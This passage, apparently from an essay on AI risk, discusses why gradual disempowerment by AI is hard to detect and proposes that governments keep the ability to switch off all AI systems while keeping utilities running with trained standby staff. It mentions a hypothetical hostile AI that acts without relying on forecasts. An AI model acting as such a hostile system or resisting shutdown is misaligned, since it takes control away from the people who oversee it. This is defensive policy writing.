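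Gradual disempowerment is even harder to defend against, because there is no attack to detect. Defenders would have to judge which of many useful changes will later be impossible to undo, which requires forecasting further ahead than any single firm must to keep automating.

Defenders can avoid some of these difficulties as a hostile AI would, by relying less on forecasts. Without knowing which AI system will fail, or when, a government can require that people be able to switch off all of them and keep the electricity and water running afterwards. It then has to pay for staff who seem unnecessary for years, and test them regularly so that they keep their skills.
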